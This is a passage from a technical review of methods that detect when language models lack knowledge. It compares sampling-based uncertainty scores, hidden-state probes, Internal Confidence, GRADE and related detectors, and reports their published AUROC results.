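Answers can also vary because a question has several correct ones. Owain Evans suggested an example to Kadavath and colleagues: "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]." A model could give ten different numbers, all correct, and get the maximum semantic entropy for ten answers, 2.30 nats. A model that knew nothing about composite numbers could also be right about three quarters of the time by naming numbers in that range at random. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that every method it tested gave higher uncertainty scores when a question had several valid answers.

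Grouping answers by meaning doesn't solve this, because two correct answers can mean different things or differ in precision. Llama 2 sometimes said that the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service in 1998 and sometimes on 1 October 1998. The first answer doesn't imply the second, so Farquhar and colleagues' program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) proposes to take such relations into account, so that "in the 1920s" would count as support for "in the early 20th century".

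Longer answers make this problem worse because two paragraphs rarely imply each other in full. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of groups. When each of the ten answers has its own group, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10 for every question, so it can no longer rank them. Splitting the text into claims avoids this but requires more model calls.

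When a question is ambiguous, models often choose one interpretation without mentioning it and answer with little variation. In the tests in *Why Don't You Know?*, such answers got lower uncertainty scores than ordinary wrong answers, and the models almost never asked what the user meant.

### Calls and access

The methods differ widely in how many calls to the model they need. This table shows the number of calls for one short answer, including the call that generates the answer, with the settings from the original experiments.

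| Method | Calls | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, perplexity | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text |
| P(IK) | 1, before any answer | Weights, and graded answers for training |
| P(True) | 2, or 6 with five samples shown | Token probabilities |
| Agreement plus stated confidence | 2 or more | Text |
| Semantic entropy | 11, plus comparisons | Text, or token probabilities for the full version |
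| Reworded questions | 11, plus rewording and comparisons | Text, or token probabilities for the wording score |
| SelfCheckGPT with prompts | 21, plus 20 comparisons per sentence | Text |

Semantic entropy groups answers by comparing each new one with a member of each existing group until it finds a match. For ten answers, that takes nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if none do, and each pair needs a check in both directions. A small model can do this with little compute when the answers are short.

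With reasoning models, compute goes mainly to generating the answers, because each one requires a new chain of thought. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that sampling methods use an order of magnitude more compute than a single answer, which is why many researchers look for signals that need only one. A compromise is to ask twice and request a confidence each time. In Del and colleagues' tests, this combination had a higher average AUROC in all three subject areas than eight answers judged by agreement alone or stated confidence alone, and it used about a quarter of the compute.

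## What do a model's internal states reveal?

Before a model starts its answer, it has processed the whole question and computed a hidden state for every token of the question at every layer. If missing knowledge changes these states, a detector could find the gap before the model answers. A detector that waits for the answer still needs only one, whereas sampling methods need several.

### How a model recalls a fact

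Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced recall through two older open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". The prompt has a subject (Beats Music) and a relation (is owned by). In their account, recall takes three steps:

1. Early layers enrich the subject. The MLPs add many associated facts to the hidden state of the last token of the name.
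2. Attention carries the relation to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token extracts the fact that fits the relation from the subject's hidden state.

To test the first step, they turned the subject's hidden state into a ranking of words, using the calculation the model normally applies at its final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

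For the other steps, they blocked attention from the last token to earlier ones, a few neighboring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the predicted word by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the relation cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

Recall does not always follow these three steps. Attention extracted the fact this way in only about 70% of the predictions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some parts of the attention mechanism draw the answer from the relation's tokens as well as the subject's. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts can take more than one route through the layers.

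Geva and colleagues studied only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their account needs to be extended to cover failures. If a model never learned about a subject, its early layers have little to add, and the hidden state at the subject's name should look different from that of a familiar subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, cite a proposal that hallucinations arise when early layers don't enrich the subject enough or when later layers fail to extract the right fact. The first failure resembles a fact that the model never learned, and the second a fact that it stored but can't recall. Both could leave a trace before the answer, but a learned error probably leaves less of one. If training linked the latest Summer Olympics to Tokyo, the model would presumably enrich the subject and extract the answer as it does for a true fact.

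### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a trace with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state x into simpler parts:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a direction (a fixed list of numbers), each a is the strength of the corresponding direction, and b is a constant. For any given token, most strengths are zero, so only a few directions are active. Researchers call these directions features because many stand for a recognizable property.

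The team asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active for one group but not the other. The features that best separated the groups did so for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active for LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active for the invented player Wilson Brown, the invented film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

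A feature could go along with unfamiliar names without having any effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of the feature's direction to the hidden state:

new x = x + αd

Strengthening the "unfamiliar" feature made the smaller model's chat version decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the "familiar" feature only slightly reduced refusals overall, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had declined to discuss before. The "unfamiliar" feature also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which would interfere with the extraction step.

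The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so the result shows what effect the feature can have, but not how much effect it normally has. A second test gives better evidence of its normal effect. The researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer write anything in the "unfamiliar" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

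Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), discussed in the article *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs*, reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the paper, a circuit that makes the model decline to answer is on by default, and features for known entities suppress it. This suppression can cause a hallucination, for instance if the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact in question.

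Whether a model recognizes a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that person or thing. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, collected facts about 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. For 1,865 of these, about half, Gemma 2 2B could recall at least one fact and failed on at least one other, so a detector of familiar names can't separate the facts the model recalls from those it doesn't.

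### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether the model will answer correctly, from its hidden states. Building one takes six steps:

1. Collect questions with reference answers.
2. Have the model answer each question, and label it y = 1 if the answer is right and y = 0 if it is wrong. Several answers per question make the label more reliable.
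3. Record the hidden state x at a fixed place, often the last token of the question.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the recorded states and their labels.
5. Repeat this for other layers, and choose the layer that works best on a separate set of questions.
6. Test the probe on questions that played no part in the earlier steps, preferably about different subjects.

The classifier computes the probability p that the model's answer will be right:

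p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the hidden state, and b is a constant. Suppose that a hidden state had only two numbers, x = (2, −1), and that training had produced w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3. Then

w · x + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8

and p = σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Training chooses w and b to minimize the average of

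loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the answer was right and 1.17 if it was wrong, so the probe's confident mistakes add the most to its loss.

Tamoyan and colleagues trained such probes on Gemma 2 models of both sizes and got an AUROC of about 0.90, but their labels make the task easier than it sounds. They counted a fact as known if the tokens of the right answer were mostly among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if those tokens were mostly in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A model that ranks the right word 400th will not output it, so many of these "known" facts could be gaps by the usual definition. The labels also leave out facts between the two extremes, which are the hardest to classify.

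They then changed the test prompts without retraining the probes. The table gives the average accuracy for Gemma 2 2B; guessing would score about 51%.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Quotation marks around the name | 80% |
| An irrelevant sentence first | 79% |
| The same request first put as a question | 76% |
| Three facts about other subjects first | 75% |
| Three facts about the same subject first | 65% |

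The last row matters most in practice, because a conversation about a film usually mentions several facts about it before the next question.

### From statements to questions

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built the first well-known probe of this kind, a classifier trained to recognize false statements from a model's hidden states. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* that the text in such studies did not always come from the model being examined. A probe that judges statements can show that a model registers a statement as false, but not that the model will fail to answer a question. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva instead probed the hidden states for the name in the question. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the probe's performance correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about that name.

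Ji and colleagues had Llama 2 7B carry out 15 kinds of task, including translation and summarization, and labeled the responses with three automatic measures. A small neural network then predicted whether each response would contain hallucinations, using the hidden state at the last token of the whole request. It was right 84% of the time on average and took 0.05 seconds per request, compared with the 3.37 seconds Llama took to write a response. When the researchers asked Llama whether it could respond accurately, its answer was almost always yes.

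In another test, the network was 80% accurate at distinguishing BBC headlines from 2020, which were probably in the model's training data, from 2024 headlines, which could not have been. Ji and colleagues matched the two sets for length and general content, but headlines four years apart still differ in the people and events they mention, so the network may have learned to recognize the period.

The best layer to probe differed across these studies. Ji and colleagues got their best results from the deepest layers and note that Azaria and Mitchell got theirs from the middle. In Gemma 2 2B, Tamoyan and colleagues' probes were already near their best at the fifth layer. The best layer seems to depend on the model, the task and the token, so researchers have to search for it each time.

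### Internal Confidence

Training a probe requires labeled answers. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, avoid this with a method called Internal Confidence. The prompt asks the model to say only "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer a question, but the model never writes its reply. A program reads the probability of "Yes" from a hidden state h:

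P(Yes | h) = e^(z_Yes) / (e^(z_Yes) + e^(z_No))

The z values are the scores that the model's output weights assign to the two words. Normally a model applies these weights only at the last layer. Internal Confidence applies them to the hidden state of each token n at each layer l, and takes a weighted average:

IC = Σ_n Σ_l w(n, l) · P(Yes | h(n, l))

The weights are largest at the last token and the last layer and shrink quickly with distance from them. For a layer k steps below the last, the weight is proportional to e^(−k²), so the last layer gets 72% of the total, the one below it 27%, and the rest about 1%. The same rule applies to tokens. The last two tokens at the last two layers therefore get about 97% of the weight, and the score is close to a weighted average of those four readings.

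Chen and colleagues average because the most informative spot is often near, but not exactly at, the end of the prompt and the top of the model. Finding the exact spot would require labeled questions. The table gives the average AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, over trivia, science questions and grade-school math.

| Model | P(Yes) at the last token and layer | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 59.8 | 59.8 |
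| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.5 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.9 | 67.1 |

Even the best of these averages, 67.1, is too low for Internal Confidence to decide alone when a model should abstain.

The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. On trivia with Qwen, it took 0.2 seconds per question and had an AUROC of 71.9, while the sequence probability of a finished answer took 2.5 seconds and reached 76.9. On math problems, which need longer answers, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds and scored 66.8, while sequence probability took 25.1 seconds and scored 68.5. The paper describes 66.8 as the best score on math, but sequence probability scores higher in its own table. A system could use a fast first check like this to decide which questions need retrieval or a larger model.

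Internal Confidence also has trouble with confident errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, P(Yes) at the last token and layer scored 39.6 for Phi and 43.3 for Llama. These scores are worse than chance because P(Yes) tended to be higher on questions the models got wrong. Internal Confidence raised the scores to 56.4 and 63.2, but for this test it needed 100 labeled questions, which Chen and colleagues used to find a better layer.

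### GRADE

Hidden states contain much information unrelated to knowledge, such as the length and style of the prompt. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) try to cancel some of this out by comparing hidden states with a gradient. A gradient gives, for each weight, how much a measure of error (the loss) would change if the weight changed slightly. Developers use gradients to update weights in training, but GRADE leaves the weights unchanged. The idea is that the update needed for a question indicates how much the model would have to learn.

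1. Run the model on the question and record the matrix h in each layer's MLP. It has one row of numbers for each token.
2. Compute a loss. Before an answer exists, this is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Afterwards, it is −Σ ln p over the tokens of the model's own answer.
3. Compute the gradient g of the loss for the MLP's output weights. It equals Δᵀh, where Δ holds the error signal at each token.
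4. Project g onto the space spanned by the rows of h. This gives A = g hᵀ(h hᵀ)⁺, where ⁺ marks a generalized inverse.
5. Divide the stable rank of AᵀA by the stable rank of h hᵀ.
6. Feed the resulting ratios, one per layer, to a small neural network trained on labeled questions.

The projection loses no information because every row of g is a weighted sum of the rows of h. It expresses the gradient with one coordinate per token, so that the two matrices in step 5 have the same size and can be compared.

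Stable rank measures how many directions a matrix effectively uses. Ordinary rank counts every direction, however slight, so in practice it depends on where one stops counting. In one of the paper's examples it is 269 with one cut-off and 299 with another. Stable rank counts each direction in proportion to its size:

stable rank = Σ λ_i / λ_1

where the λ values are the matrix's singular values, which give the size of each direction, and λ_1 is the largest. Values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 8/4 = 2, and four equal values give 4. (The version that uses the answer squares each value first.) If the stable rank is 2 for the gradient and 8 for the hidden states, the ratio is 0.25. A longer prompt tends to raise both numbers, so the ratio should change less than either.

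To check this, Wang and colleagues used questions that Llama 3.1 8B got wrong even with a retrieved document in the prompt. The model lacked the answer in every case, so a good signal should not vary with length. The correlation with length was 0.59 for the rank of the hidden states, 0.36 for the gradient's stable rank and 0.18 for the ratio, so the ratio reduces the dependence on length but does not remove it.

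The main experiments covered three models with seven to nine billion weights and six benchmarks. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B. Align-P is a 2025 probe that reads hidden states before the model answers.

| Benchmark | Internal Confidence | Align-P | GRADE before the answer | GRADE after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.669 | 0.793 | 0.888 | 0.841 |
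| TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.774 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.651 | 0.806 | 0.810 | 0.857 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.651 | 0.506 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 0.639 | 0.766 | 0.767 | 0.893 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.627 | 0.607 | 0.841 | 0.962 |

GRADE worked better on simple factual questions when applied before the model answered, but usually worked better on multi-step questions when applied afterward. Across three models, six benchmarks and two metrics (accuracy and AUROC), GRADE after the answer was best in 19 of 36 comparisons and GRADE before the answer in 14. Align-P was best in the other 3, all for accuracy on MMLU. With Llama, Align-P was 76% accurate on MMLU although its AUROC was at chance, which can happen when a detector gives almost every question the more common label.

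The training and test questions were also relatively clear-cut. Wang and colleagues sampled five or ten answers per question, and on most benchmarks kept only questions the model got right at least 80% or at most 20% of the time. This removed 8–23% of the questions, including most of those about facts the model knows weakly.

They also collected 500 questions to which a model kept giving the same wrong answer. GRADE flagged 72.6% of them and Align-P 67.5%, while checking for agreement among samples flagged none. Internal signals can therefore catch some errors that repeated sampling misses. But because the model got all 500 questions wrong, the test measures recall and not false alarms.

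The paper's proposal that the ratio measures missing knowledge is less certain. The correct answer does not enter the loss, so the gradient points toward increasing the model's confidence in what it already predicts. The ratios are also similar for known and unknown facts, and only their pattern across layers differs. The neural network is trained on labeled examples to recognize which patterns go with errors, so the evidence supports GRADE more as a predictor of errors than as a measure of how much knowledge a model lacks.

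### Combining several signals

Token probabilities, entropy and hidden states can each miss errors that another catches. *HaluNet* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) feeds all three into one small network. The network averages the log-probabilities and entropies over the answer, scans the sequence of hidden states for local patterns, and learns how much weight to give each signal. The answering model itself produced the training labels by comparing its answers with the reference answers in three rounds.

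Three people then labeled a balanced set of answers, and 284 remained after the researchers removed ambiguous cases. On these, HaluNet had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.769 for SelfCheckGPT, 0.757 for semantic entropy and 0.753 for P(True). Of the 20% of answers that HaluNet rated riskiest, 96.5% were wrong. Logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, reached 0.835 with the same signals, so most of HaluNet's lead over the sampling methods came from training on these signals, not from the network's design. Some questions came with a supporting passage, so not every error was a knowledge gap.

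Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, widened the search by adding two kinds of signal, the pattern of attention and the size of each layer's contributions to the hidden state. They trained a network on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four kinds of signal, then selected a few that worked well together and called the result BEATRICE. The training questions required combining several facts, while three of the test sets contained simpler questions of a kind absent from the training data. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3.5-9B answering without documents.

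| Detector | Similar to training | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEATRICE | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| Everything except hidden states | 0.832 | 0.900 | 0.754 | 0.825 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.805 | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.901 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.758 | 0.917 |

Adding the other signals to hidden states improved detection by at most about 0.02. A detector could do almost as well without hidden states on familiar questions, but the gap was larger on new ones. The sampling methods performed best on TriviaQA, where the model answered 71% of questions correctly, and Liu and colleagues found that BEATRICE's leads on the other two new sets were not statistically significant. However, BEATRICE needed only one answer, while the sampling methods drew ten more.

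Liu and colleagues also retrained the detector after removing parts of the text from its input. Removing the answer's tokens lowered its score the most, though only by about 0.01 without documents. A detector that reads the question alone can prevent the model from writing a wrong answer, but it may miss evidence that appears only when the model generates an answer.

### Access, labels and transfer

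All these methods need the model's hidden states, and GRADE also needs gradients, which take extra computation and memory. Outsiders can't get either for most commercial models. Developers could use these detectors on their own models, but the published tests mostly cover open models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so it is unclear how well the detectors would work on the strongest models.

Except for Internal Confidence, the detectors also need labeled answers, often in large numbers. Liu and colleagues used 30,000 training questions, and Tong and colleagues' training sets ranged from about 12,000 to 130,000. Another language model can label the answers cheaply, and its labels matched the human ones 94% of the time in Tong and colleagues' human-labeled sample. But the labeling model still needs reference answers, so detectors are hardest to train in specialized fields where nobody has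 prepared them.

Detectors trained on internal states do not transfer reliably to new tasks. A network that Ji and colleagues trained on question answering was 73% accurate on new kinds of questions and 65% accurate on translation. When trained on translation and tested on questions, it was 37.5% accurate. Training on varied data helps. Tong and colleagues found that a detector trained on three datasets together usually matched or beat one trained only on the target dataset.

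A new model usually requires a new probe, because its hidden states encode information differently. However, Ji and colleagues found that Mistral 7B's hidden states could predict Llama 2's errors on questions with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 82.6% using Llama 2's own hidden states. This is useful when a model's weights are secret, but it suggests that the probe, like P(IK), partly measures how hard a question is for any model.

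## Do internal signals track knowledge, or something that goes with it?

A probe can predict a model's errors without detecting what the model knows. Models tend to fail on hard questions and on obscure names, and hidden states contain information about both. Since Mistral's hidden states could predict Llama 2's errors, at least part of the signal depends little on the particular model. The rest may reflect knowledge, in which case a probe might find facts that a model has stored but doesn't express. If it reflects only difficulty or familiarity, a probe will miss errors about easy, familiar subjects.

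### Knowledge that a model does not express

The best evidence for unexpressed knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They argue that a single answer is a poor test of knowledge, because it depends on the wording of the question and the decoding method. Instead, they test how well a model ranks possible answers. Take a set of correct answers, a set of plausible wrong ones, and a score S(q, a) that uses the model to estimate whether a is a correct answer to question q. Then

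K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

K is like an AUROC for a single question, and is 1 if a score ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states gives a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues call the first kind of score "internal" and the second "external", but both are intrinsic.

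One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores.

| Answer | Correct | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
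| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. Sequence probability ranks three of them correctly, so K is 0.375. P(True) ranks five correctly, counting the tie between Volvo Buses and BMW Group as a failure, so K is 0.625. The probe ranks all eight correctly, so K is 1. This is weak evidence for the probe, because a score that favored answers containing "Volvo" would also get all eight right. That shortcut would rarely help with the study's questions about spouses, authors and record labels.

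The full study used about 1,700 questions. For each one, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model judge them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on questions that shared no subjects or answers with the test questions, so it couldn't learn the tested facts during training. The probe beat sequence probability, a length-corrected version of it, and P(True) in all 12 combinations of three models and four types of fact. Its average K exceeded that of the best output score by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, an average of 40%. In a smaller test with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%.

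For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. Repeated sampling can't recover these facts in practice. When Gekhman and colleagues chose the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to only 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates.

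However, a model can rank an answer first without knowing the fact. A model that has learned only that an author is Hungarian could put the one Hungarian name at the top of the list. The size of the gap would also shrink with a better output score and grow with a better probe. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output score, but the researchers tested only three, and unlike the probe, none of them had learned from labeled examples.

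*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a similar result for numbers. Linear models trained on hidden states and a few dozen labeled examples often estimated less common economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did. Here too, inference could explain part of the advantage. If the hidden state for a region indicates that it is urban and rich, a linear model may need only a few dozen examples to estimate the region's unemployment rate, even if the language model never stored the figure.

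### Signals that belong to one skill

If hidden states contained a general signal for truth, a probe trained on one kind of question should work on others. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the tokens that contain the answer. These probes detected errors better than existing methods, but they generalized only across tasks that require similar skills, which is evidence against a universal truth signal. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, report that on new datasets these probes did only slightly better than a baseline using the model's output scores.

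Results also depend on the test material. Many early studies used artificial true and false statements. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, built more realistic datasets for two open models and only partly confirmed the earlier findings. Generalizing to text the models had written themselves remained difficult, although that is the text a detector has to classify.

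### When a model recalls the wrong thing

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, and not whether what it recalls is true. Suppose a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". It knows nothing about her, so the name contributes little to the answer. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is using a strong association from its training text, where the two names often occur together. The correct answer is Honolulu, but the same association would give the right answer to a question about where he taught law. (Cheang and colleagues use "studied in Chicago" as their example of a correct answer, but Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

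They call the Portland answer an unassociated hallucination and the Chicago answer an associated one. To tell them apart, they test how much each answer depends on the subject's name:

1. Run the prompt and record the probabilities P for the next token.
2. Run it again while blocking attention to the tokens of the name, and record the new probabilities Q.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart P and Q are.
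4. Call a wrong answer associated if its divergence is greater than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

The formula is

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The divergence is 0 if blocking the name doesn't change the probabilities, and it can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. If there were only two possible cities and blocking the name cut Chicago's probability from 80% to 10%, the divergence would be about 0.28.

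Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues measured how well several signals separate each kind of hallucination from correct answers. The table shows the results as AUROCs. Its first three rows are probes, and popularity is an extrinsic signal, the number of Wikipedia page views.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
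|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

For Llama, the range is 0.48–0.69 for associated hallucinations and 0.86–0.93 for unassociated ones. This contrast is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the errors. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that measures this dependence can hardly distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention. Confident errors are probably also more likely to count as associated, because blocking the name can change concentrated probabilities more than ones that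 are already spread out. This would help explain why answer probability does no better than chance. Still, the test identifies a sizable group of errors that resemble correct recall, and even the best probe detects them poorly.

Associated hallucinations are also concentrated among more popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about. For roughly the least popular third of subjects, they made up only 1% of Llama's answers, while unassociated hallucinations made up 94%.

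 For the most popular subjects, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated hallucinations accounted for 29% of the errors there.

The same difference affects training. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had hallucinated and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. The table gives the share of new questions it then declined.

| Errors used in training | Unassociated errors declined | Associated errors declined | Correct answers declined |
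|---|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% | Not given |

After training on unassociated errors, the model declined to answer questions that had led to associated errors no more often than questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised its refusal rate on them to only 33%.

### Would another model's states do as well?

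If a model has privileged knowledge of its own abilities, its hidden states should predict its errors better than another model's hidden states do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. To predict Qwen's errors, for example, they trained separate probes on the hidden states that Qwen, Gemma, Llama and an embedding model (which only turns text into numbers so that texts can be compared) produced for the question. They trained every probe on the same labels, which recorded whether Qwen answered correctly.

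On the full test sets, a model's own states gave no consistent advantage. Only Gemma's states did better than the best alternative on factual questions, and they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that Gemma's states represent questions better in general, rather than holding special information about Gemma.

But the models were right or wrong together on 77–83% of the factual questions. If Llama and Qwen usually fail on the same questions, a probe trained to predict Llama's failures will also predict Qwen's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table gives the AUROC of a model's own states minus that of the best outside source, averaged over layers. The ranges cover three sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems.

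| Model | Facts, all questions | Facts, disagreements | Math, all questions | Math, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.017 to +0.021 | +0.023 to +0.034 | −0.025 to −0.006 | −0.035 to −0.010 |
| Llama | −0.012 to +0.002 | +0.018 to +0.032 | −0.014 to −0.005 | −0.011 to +0.012 |
| Qwen | −0.010 to −0.005 | +0.015 to +0.016 | −0.011 to 0.000 | −0.060 to −0.004 |

Where the models disagreed, each model's own states had a small but statistically significant advantage on all three sets of factual questions, and none on math. This makes sense if success on a math problem depends mostly on the problem, while success on a factual question also depends on what a particular model learned. The advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onward, which fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall. In a further test, the larger Qwen3-32B had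 an advantage on two of the three factual sets.

The advantage is too small to be of much practical use. The published figures imply that even a model's own states had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the factual disagreements. Some of the gap may also arise because, when Llama is right exactly where Qwen is wrong, an outside probe that partly tracks Llama's success will point in the wrong direction for Qwen. But that would still mean that hidden states contain information specific to one model.

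Much of the remaining signal seems to be familiarity with the subject. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, ran the model on these words, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. On the factual sets, this probe kept 54–75% of the original probe's advantage over chance. Its input would be much the same for a question about where Obama was born and one about where he taught.

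### What hidden states add to the visible output

Even a signal specific to one model may be redundant if the output already reveals it. Li and colleagues built a strong baseline from the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities, and agreement among samples. They then measured

gain = AUROC with hidden states − AUROC without them

One task was to give the identifiers of cybersecurity techniques and weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

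| Task | Model | Without hidden states | With hidden states | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

On the identifier task, a baseline that used only the identifier reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, compared with 0.944 for hidden states alone. Without this baseline, the hidden-state result would look excellent. The same identifiers could appear in both the training and test questions, so the baseline could learn which ones exist. The tiny gain from adding hidden states is therefore weak evidence of how much they would help with facts a detector hasn't seen before. They may help more there, as they did when Liu and colleagues tested their detector on new kinds of questions.

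In the multiple-choice result, the gain from hidden states depended on what text the baseline received. When Li and colleagues gave the Llama baseline only the text of the chosen option, hidden states added 0.060. When they also included Llama's full response, which usually contained an explanation, the gain fell to 0.039.

A model's output scores can also contain information that its final answer doesn't show. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. Its output score for "YES" was always higher than its score for "NO", but the gap tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. The gap had an AUROC of 0.887, and requiring a larger gap for a "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A probe on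 the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964, so much of the hidden knowledge it appeared to find was already available in the output scores. For the version with 8 billion weights, the probe's lead over the output scores shrank to 0.008.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. But their result doesn't account for the findings in *Inside-Out*. Its measure, K, depends only on how a score ranks answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every score leaves K unchanged. The tasks also differ. Villuri and colleagues use logic problems, whose premises are in the prompt, whereas *Inside-Out* tests obscure facts, which have to come from the model's weights.

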